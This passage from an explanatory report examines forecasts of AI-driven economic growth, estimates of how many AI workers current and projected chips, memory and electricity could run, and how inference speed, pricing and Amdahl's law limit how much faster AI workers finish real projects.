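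The formula also keeps growth tied to births. If the population is constant, n is zero and so is long-run growth, however good the machines become. Copyable workers break that link only if Φ is above 1 or if they can take over the last task.

### How the numbers have moved

These results come from the version of March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti marked "Preliminary — the numbers may change". Their January slides used σ = 0.5 and estimated that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. A February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) has the same figure, but the March version has 3 points. Estimates of automation's share of past growth have also varied, from "around half" in the summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future* (2026), to 87 percent for private business in the March version.

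The forecast of a slow start has changed less between versions than the claims about long-run growth. In the January version, forecast output in 2060 was 19 percent above trend instead of 13 percent. But Φ was 1.40 in the main scenario, so growth eventually exploded even if people always kept a shrinking share of tasks. By March, Φ had dropped below 1, and growth in the same scenario no longer exploded. The latest version, by Jones and Tonetti, is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper dated November 2026.

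### A worker with no weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that the model contains hardly anything specific to AI. Coey calls the historical accounting very reasonable but doubts that we can learn much about the future from it. The model's parameters come from more than 40 years of data, while the most important news about AI comes from the last three to five years. AI might make it easier for scientists to combine earlier discoveries or choose promising experiments, which would change λ and β.

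Coey also points out that ideas in the model improve all tasks. In practice, companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back, because improving those would be most valuable. In the two-task example, the remaining human task ends up with 99 percent of spending, so automating it would be very profitable. But firms had a similar incentive in the past. Jones and Tonetti already assume that firms automate the most expensive labour first, and firms still automated less than 2 percent of remaining tasks a year. The objection succeeds only if AI makes automating those tasks easier as well as more profitable.

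Coey also suggests letting AI research speed itself up separately from other research, and including tasks that people and machines do together, where a better machine makes the person more productive. He would also add digital workers, whose number grows with investment. Machines in the model already replace people in some tasks, and firms can invest in more of them. But these machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, at a pace that Jones and Tonetti based on the past. An AI worker that learned like a person could take over many tasks at once. Coey admits that suggesting these extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

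Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, goes further and argues that σ stops mattering for human labour once people no longer do the tasks that limit production. Jones and Tonetti list some of these tasks that may need people for decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He refers to a later version of the model with σ = 0.2, in which growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

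McCluskey blames the slow growth in the model almost entirely on σ, but the equations give more weight to the pace of automation. As long as capital's share of income stays constant and miscellaneous gains are zero, income per person grows at about

0.5 + x/(1−σ)

percent a year, where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that firms automate each year. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the second term by only 40 percent. To reach 30 percent growth at σ = 0.3, firms would have to automate about 21 percent of the remaining tasks every year. That is roughly twelve times the historical rate for private business and five times the rate for the computer industry. At the historical rate, halving the number of tasks left to people takes 41 years. At 21 percent a year it would take a little over three.

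The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon AI and robots could do nearly everything. The industrial record is not enough to settle this, because no past machine could learn new jobs across the whole economy. McCluskey's evidence has a similar gap, because it comes from AI models' fast progress on tests of mental work. He claims the same pattern will hold for physical work, where he says robot hardware is now the main constraint. He also expects weak links, such as an energy shortage, to remain after 2030, but thinks most of them will not involve human labour.

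### What the economists answer

Jones accepts that growth could eventually accelerate a great deal. In the journal article, also published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he writes that annual growth could exceed 5 percent if AI automated almost all the weak links, and he expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall somewhere between business as usual and a dramatic acceleration. He is cautious partly because electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet each transformed parts of the American economy without changing its long-run growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's reply applies here too, since none of these inventions made it possible to build workers. Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic at the end of June 2026, after finishing the article.

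Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reply more directly to forecasts from AI companies. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing extremely fast, and they agree that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit growth. But they think growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.7 percent, income doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. They think few people would predict such gains if asked how rich they expected to be.

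They list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

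The second condition is a reply to the claim that people would no longer be a weak link once AI workers could do every task. If people still wanted some services from other people, spending would shift towards those services as everything else became cheap. People would then remain the weak link because of what customers prefer, however capable the machines were. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such preferences very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They would also reject the fifth condition, since in their calculation cheap AI labour alone could bring growth to 30 percent.

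Moll and Imas have bet that American income per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 10 percent, twice their own baseline.

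## How many AI workers the available hardware can run

An AI workforce of any size needs chips to run on. In principle, a simple division gives the number of workers that a stock of chips can support:

workers = computing power available / computing power that one worker needs

Outsiders can estimate the computing power fairly well. OpenAI discloses how much electricity its data centres can draw, and from this Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The amount one worker needs, which is Restrepo's α for the job in question, is far less certain. Researchers have three ways of setting it:

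- They estimate how many operations a human brain performs each second and assume that an AI worker needs as many.
- They estimate how many words a person thinks in a working day and convert them into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
- They time people on a set of tasks and count the tokens that a model uses to complete the same tasks.

### Seven million workers at one company

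Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) starts with the number of tokens that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced in a day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output from both hardware and usage. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running its models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day at realistic rates of use. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as many again for software that calls the model directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got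 a median of 19 trillion.

People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives nearly 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Timed tasks suggest it is often worth less. On software tasks from the research organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the number of workers to between 2.4 and 24 million. In translation, a GPT-5 token is worth more, because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would need to think it through.

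| Basis for the estimate | What one worker needs | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain operations | 10^15 operations a second | 116,000 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 79 million |
| Timed software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combination of the two token methods | | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to about 300 million) |

The brain-based figure of about 116,000 comes from dividing 10^25 operations a day by 86,400 seconds, which gives 1.16 × 10^20 a second, and then dividing by 10^15. Epoch AI describes this figure as around 500 times smaller than its own 7 million, but the ratio is only about 60. A ratio of 500 would fit the "tens of millions" of workers in Denain and colleagues' summary of their essay, so it may be left over from an earlier calculation. The comparison also mixes units, because a machine that matches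 a brain and never stops works three eight-hour shifts a day. The 116,000 machines would therefore do the work of about 350,000 people, a twentieth of 7 million.

The timed tasks are the best of the three guides because they measure finished work, although they cover only software. The brain method depends on the brain's operations per second, which nobody has measured well. At 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range that Restrepo uses, OpenAI's chips would run just 116 workers.

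These counts cover only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. At $10 per million tokens, an hour's worth of debugging with GPT-5 cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same work.

### Agents on the memory shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers the world's new hardware could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many such chips manufacturers can make. They projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents this memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. They defined an agent as a single copy of a leading model that runs without a break.

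The result is 33 to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stops runs for as long as 4.2 people work in 40-hour weeks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The table compares the three figures with a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion people:

| | Agents at once | Equivalent in 40-hour weeks | Share of world workforce |
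|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, low estimate | 33 million | 139 million | 4% |
| Leading models, high estimate | 171 million | 718 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 230% |

These figures compare hours of running time, and an hour of an agent's work need not equal an hour of a person's. Agents read and write much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies. If an agent needed ten hours to do what a person does in one, 33 million agents would replace about 14 million people. If it needed only one hour to do what takes a person ten, they would replace 1.4 billion. The estimate therefore depends more on how much an agent gets done in an hour than on the number of chips.

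The estimate also assumes that all the hardware is operating and used only to run AI workers. Data centres may open late, and developers need chips for research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. Customers would also have to pay for the work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, developers would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore think a glut of agents is possible.

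The 7 million figure covers only one company, so the step from it to hundreds of millions should not be read as growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI chips at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each had supported as many workers as each of OpenAI's 480,000 did, the total would already have been about 230 million. This falls inside the range for 2027 because the 2025 method converts tokens into days of human work, while the later one counts hours.

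AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed.

### Why memory is scarce

To produce each token, the processor has to read the model's weights and the session's context from memory. All the sessions on a machine share the weights, but each has its own context, which is the text that copy of the model has read and written so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it can read all the weights in 0.87 milliseconds. If users send prompts of 8,000 tokens, adding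 sessions raises total output until about 870 share the rack and its arithmetic units are fully busy. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 sessions.

Agents often need long contexts because they work through large files and keep a record of what they have done. Long contexts greatly reduce the number of agents that the hardware can run. Epoch AI estimates that, with a model like Kimi K2.6, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. At 240,000 tokens per human day, that is enough for 7.2 billion workers with the shorter prompts and 180 million with the longer ones.

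Much of what agents process is also text they have seen before. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85 percent of agents' tokens come from saved prompts. Reusing saved text takes far less computation than processing new text, so total token counts exaggerate how much work agents do, but the saved text still has to stay in memory.

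Chip makers also need advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory stacks into one unit. Epoch AI estimates from sales data that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and over 90 percent of the capacity for the main packaging process. They used only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. More dies alone would therefore not have produced many more AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that owns the packaging process, raised capacity for it from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

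Memory looks harder to expand. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60 percent of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027, according to TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The chairman of SK Group, the parent of one of the three main memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 1 terabyte, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. That is about 3.5 times as much as a GB300 has. More memory lets each chip run more agents, but a given supply of memory is enough for fewer chips.

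### Electricity and construction time

An AI worker needs little electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The 480,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted for running models would therefore draw about 540 megawatts. Divided among 7 million workers, that is 77 watts each, about as much as an incandescent light bulb. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, each worker's electricity would cost less than 20 cents a day.

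AI chips still need a lot of electricity in total, and power stations and grid connections take years to build. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company expects to reach at least 10 gigawatts in 2027.

Larger expansions need projects that take longer. Epoch AI gives these typical lead times, from planning to use:

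| What a company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would then arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend in OpenAI's spending would otherwise suggest. Determined companies can build faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while such projects usually take a year or two.

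### How fast the hardware is growing

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI finds that the memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips, the amount of data they can read per second, has grown faster, at 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. For a fixed model and context length, Epoch AI expects the number of tokens the world's chips can produce to grow 3.4-fold a year.

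The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Li calculated this in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* from chip sales and a model of how many requests each chip can serve. Newer chips handle long contexts much better. In Li's model, a GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the H200, an older Nvidia chip.

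That rate probably won't last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same research, says that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in total capacity is heading toward that lower rate. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what Li's model predicted. Such a shortfall lowers the number of agents but affects the growth rate only if it differs between old and new chips.

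At the end of 2027, agents could run for as many hours as between 140 and 700 million full-time workers. If those hours grew 3.4-fold each year, they would pass those of the world's workforce of 3.5 billion between early 2029 and the middle of 2030. This assumes that leading models need no more hardware per copy than they do now.

### Demand for tokens

Demand has been growing faster than the hardware. The number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across the industry, according to figures in Epoch AI's May 2026 study. The study estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, based on these figures and the habits of heavy users. The chips could supply 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, so supply may still have exceeded demand for short prompts but was already tight for long ones.

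There were signs of a shortage of AI chips in early 2026. The hourly price of renting one rose by about 30 percent. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged.

The gap between tenfold growth in demand for tokens and 3.4-fold growth in supply cannot persist, because people can only use the tokens that chips produce. Higher prices would push some users towards smaller models. Part of the growth in demand comes from agents rereading their own context, so demand for useful work has probably grown less than tenfold.

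### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Developers can also get more work out of the chips they already have. In *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter from 2023 onwards, or 13-fold a year.

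Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes one of the steepest falls in the cost of a given level of AI performance. A model from OpenAI's o3 series, released in the first half of 2025, answered about 81 percent of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question. By comparison, the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.5 a year between 1940 and 2001.

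Prices fall fastest for new abilities. On average, the price of a given score fell by 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reached it, and by 32 percent a quarter (about fivefold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. In that case, some of the fall in price comes from shrinking profits rather than from chips doing more work.

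An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Both studies rely on test scores, and developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. Customers also save less than these price falls would allow, because they don't switch to the cheapest model every week.

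### How much growth comes from chips and how much from efficiency

A rough calculation separates the two. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Dividing the fall in price by 1.3 removes this gain and leaves the part due to better software and lower profits. Multiplying that by the growth in hardware capacity gives the growth in the number of workers at a fixed level of ability:

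| | Average fall in price | Fall two years after a level is first reached |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price | 13× | 4.7× |
| Part due to better software and lower profits | 10× | 3.6× |
| Yearly growth in hardware capacity | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| Yearly growth in number of workers | 34× | 12× |

Measured in doublings, chips account for about a third of the growth in the first column and half in the second. Both totals are upper limits on what the hardware could run, because lower profits make AI work cheaper without freeing any chips.

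Such growth also applies only to workers whose ability stays the same while newer models overtake them. An employer who wants the best model gains less, because developers use much of the saving to make models more capable. In 2027, the same memory could run 33 to 171 million copies of the leading models or 1.9 billion copies of a cheaper one, which is 11 to 58 times as many. If leading models kept getting bigger, the number of copies could grow more slowly than the hardware. The total work done would still increase if each copy did enough extra work, but a count of copies would not show that increase.

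Hardware growth depends mainly on spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If total spending kept growing at 70 percent a year while the world economy grew normally, it would reach a tenth of world output in four to five years. If spending levelled off, companies would keep adding chips, but in the long run capacity would grow only as fast as chips improved. If chips improved by 30 percent a year, capacity would double about every two years and eight months, compared with every seven months today. Spending can keep growing for longer if AI workers add enough to output to pay for more chips, which is the loop in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

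## How much faster than people AI workers can work

An operator can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones, but only fast ones help with a job whose steps must be done in order. Leading models already write several times faster than a person thinks, and one of them writes about 90 times faster on special chips. The speedup for a whole project is smaller, because a model may need more steps than a person and most projects include some waiting.

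### Why each token takes time

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips read the weights the model uses for that token, called its active weights, from memory and work through the model's layers in order. The time spent reading weights limits how fast the model can write. For example, if a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights and runs on eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together read 64 terabytes a second, each pass through the weights takes about 1.6 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 640 tokens a second.

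The chips also have to exchange results. Engineers split each layer of a large model across several chips, which must combine their partial answers before the next step can begin. With more chips, reading takes less time but each exchange takes longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts both effects into a formula for the time per token:

time = 2tE(√N − 1) + W/(NB)

- t is the time a signal takes between neighbouring chips, about a millionth of a second.
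- E is the number of exchanges per token, usually four for each layer.
- N is the number of chips.
- W is the size of the weights.
- B is how fast one chip reads its memory.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights. On H100 chips, which read 3.3 terabytes a second, the formula gives:

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
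|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 82 |

Using more than 26 chips makes the model slower, however much the operator spends. At that point, exchanging data between chips takes longer than reading from memory, so doubling the memory speed would cut the time per token by only about 20 percent. As a rule of thumb, a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

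A processor's clock speed, billions of ticks a second, can exaggerate how fast a model thinks. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a typical model must do about 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence for each token. Each takes at least 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently, so a token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second. Operators can go faster by leaving part of each chip idle.

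Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens in one pass. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafted tokens, the method increases the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the cost per token by only about a tenth.

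Different hardware can remove much of the delay. The chip company Cerebras (2026) makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory next to its 900,000 cores. This memory delivers 21,000 terabytes a second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100's. Large models need several wafers, but each wafer holds complete layers, so the chips exchange results far less often. Gwern argues in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits AI to human thinking speed, since electronic circuits switch much faster than neurons. The limits in Erdil's table come from one generation of chips and the way engineers connect them.

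### Speed costs copies

Many sessions can efficiently share one set of weights, but each session adds arithmetic, results to exchange and its own context to read, which eventually slows them all down. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and each session with a 100,000-token context adds 36 gigabytes to read for every token generated. With seven such sessions, the chips spend more time reading contexts than weights.

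The highest speeds are very expensive. In Erdil's full model, doubling the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 61 to 122 tokens a second raises the cost of a million tokens nearly 170-fold, from $1.31 to about $220, if each H100 chip costs $2 an hour. At the lower speed, 58 sessions can share eight chips, while the higher speed takes 48 chips for a single session.

The same trade-off applies to the world's AI chips as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped so far can together read 68 to 75 million terabytes a second. That is enough to give only about 1.1 million copies of the 100-gigabyte model 64 terabytes a second each. Hundreds of millions of AI workers would have to share this capacity, so each would run more slowly.

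AI 2027 works through this trade to reach its forecast of a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. It considers two extreme ways to use 1,000 specialised chips, of a kind it expects in 2027, to run a model with 10 trillion parameters:

| | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Very high speed | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

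Each copy becomes 30 times faster, but the total amount of thinking falls to about a fifteenth. The forecast assumes that the leading company would choose something in between. Its detailed table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027, when the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. The summary's million copies, running at 500 words a second, would produce about two and a half times as many tokens.

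The forecast assumes that communication between chips would not slow the copies much, but Erdil's results make this doubtful at the top speed. A model with 250 layers, as AI 2027 assumes, needs about 1,000 exchanges per token. At 1,350 tokens a second, each exchange would have to take less than 0.75 microseconds, even if reading took no time. Erdil assumes that a signal takes a microsecond just to reach the next chip.

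The more moderate speed of 430 tokens a second looks safer, because OpenAI has since offered a leading model at up to 750, though only to a small group of customers. Running hundreds of thousands of copies that fast is still the less certain part of the forecast.

### What developers charge for speed

Human thought, at about 380 words a minute, comes to 8.3 tokens a second. The following speeds are all from 2026:

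| | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 118 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 120 |

The Ultrafast figure comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which announced a limited preview on Cerebras hardware in August. OpenAI describes it as up to 14 times faster than standard, which puts the standard speed at about 54. According to Cerebras, Ultrafast uses the same weights and numerical precision as the standard service, so customers do not get a weaker model. By contrast, the model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) was a smaller version of an existing one, so customers gave up some capability for speed. The figure for Kimi K2.6 comes from VentureBeat's *Cerebras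 says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*.

Customers can also buy smaller increases in speed. Astra's standard price is $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fast mode costs twice as much, and customers who can wait for their results pay half the standard price. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* gives a median speed of 84 tokens a second, measured on requests that Vercel passes on for its customers. At that speed and the fast-mode price, writing as many tokens as a person thinks in an eight-hour day would take Astra 48 minutes and cost $24. OpenAI promises large customers more than 80 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*.

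Running AI models faster has become cheaper. In February 2026, Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price, to run Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half times faster, as Willison noted in *Claude* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed speed-ups of up to 2.5 times at $40 for the newer Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2.

Customers seem to value speed highly. To match what providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. But many of those customers were probably people waiting for an answer, and Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that an agent does alone.

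### Tokens per second and finished work

A model that writes six times faster than a person thinks need not finish six times sooner. It may take more steps, go down wrong paths and start again, or wait while a program runs. The 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used on METR's hour-long software tasks are 3 to 33 times what a person thinks in an hour. If a model writes all of those tokens itself, the job takes this long:

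| Speed | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens per second | 31 minutes | 5 hours |
| 750 tokens per second | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |

At standard speed, the model might therefore be twice as fast as a person or five times slower. These figures are calculated rather than timed. They overstate the time if many of the tokens are input, which the model can process in parallel. They also leave out the time that tools take. They describe GPT-5, from 2025, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same job.

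Better models can work faster as well as make fewer mistakes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI simulated these times. The company also changed the software that connects the model to the computer, and says that this change and Astra's greater efficiency together made another set of tasks 1.9 times faster.

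Cerebras compared the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times faster on a sample from GDPval, which consists of professional work such as legal and financial documents. It finished 6.9 times faster on difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Both gains are well below the 14-fold increase in token speed. One likely reason is the wait for the first token, which Anthropic says its own fast mode does not shorten, even though it speeds up the writing that follows. An agent that sends hundreds of requests has to wait each time.

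Cerebras sells the hardware and ran or chose the tests itself. Its comparison and OpenAI's also measure one AI system against another, so neither shows how much faster an agent finishes a task than a person does. Measuring that directly would require timing people and agents on the same tasks from start to finish, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the results.

### Amdahl's law

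Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

How much faster a project runs overall depends on what share of the original time goes into the part that speeds up, and on how many times faster that part gets. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are waiting. If thinking runs 50 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the project takes 21.6 days, which is 4.6 times faster. Even instant thinking would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the project can never run more than five times faster. Hanson's emulated workers, at 1,000 times human speed, would come very close to that limit.

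The law can also be applied in reverse to the Cerebras results, to estimate how much of the original time was spent writing tokens. If token speed rose by the full factor of 14, that share was about 88 percent on the professional tasks and 92 percent on the exam questions. Infinitely fast chips would then speed up the professional tasks by less than nine times and the exam questions by less than 13. If token speed rose by less than a factor of 14 on average, writing took up a larger share and these limits are higher.

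Other work involves much more waiting. A person might spend eight hours on a change to a computer program, with six hours of reading, thinking and writing code, one hour of running tests, and one hour of waiting for a colleague to review the result. An AI worker at 50 times human speed would finish the first six hours of work in about seven minutes, but the whole task would still take over two hours. A 100-day project with ten days of thinking and 90 days of waiting for a supplier and a permit would take the same AI worker 90.2 days.

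| Type of work | Share that is thinking | Thinking 6 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 99% | 5.7 | 34 | 100 |
| Project in the first example | 80% | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Software change with tests and review | 75% | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Project that is mostly waiting | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The first increase in speed brings most of the benefit unless the work is almost all thinking. In the 80 percent project, going from 6 to 50 times human speed makes the whole project only about 50 percent faster. Since the extra speed may greatly reduce the number of copies that can run, an employer with many such projects would often do better to run more projects at a moderate speed. The extra speed makes more sense for a proof that someone needs by tomorrow, or in an emergency where each minute of delay does harm.

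### Planning around the waits

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same when the worker gets faster. People plan their projects around how fast they think, and a much faster worker would plan differently. It could do more thinking to reduce the time it spends waiting.

Suppose the 20 days of waiting in the first example come from five four-day experiments, run one after another because the researcher uses each result to help design the next. The researcher could instead plan for every likely result in advance and run all five at once. If this doubled the thinking from 80 days to 160, a person would take 164 days instead of 100, so it would not be worthwhile. A worker who thinks 50 times faster would need 3.2 days of thinking and four of waiting, and would finish in 7.2 days. That is about 14 times faster than the original 100 days, well above the supposed limit of five.

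The software task can change in the same way. If a second AI worker replaces the colleague and does the hour of review at 50 times human speed, the task takes 68 minutes, a seventh of the original eight hours. If the tests can also run on ten machines at once, they take six minutes instead of an hour, and the whole task takes about 14 minutes. That is 33 times faster than when a person did it, although the AI workers think no faster than before.

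OpenAI gives some early evidence for this. Its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, the company sees this changing to several rounds in one working day. It gives no figures, and the gain depends on how the overnight time is spent. Faster token generation shortens the time a model takes to write code and analyse results, but if a computer needs eight hours to train a new model, the researchers still have to wait that long.

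Replanning also has drawbacks. Running five experiments at once requires five sets of equipment, and some of the experiments will turn out to be useless because the first result would have ruled them out. Replanning works best on waits caused by the order of the work or by slow colleagues, and helps much less when a single step is slow, such as growing cells or letting concrete set. In the 100-day project, halving the 90 days of waiting would speed it up by a factor of 1.8, far more than any increase in thinking speed could.

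## Whether more copies get more done

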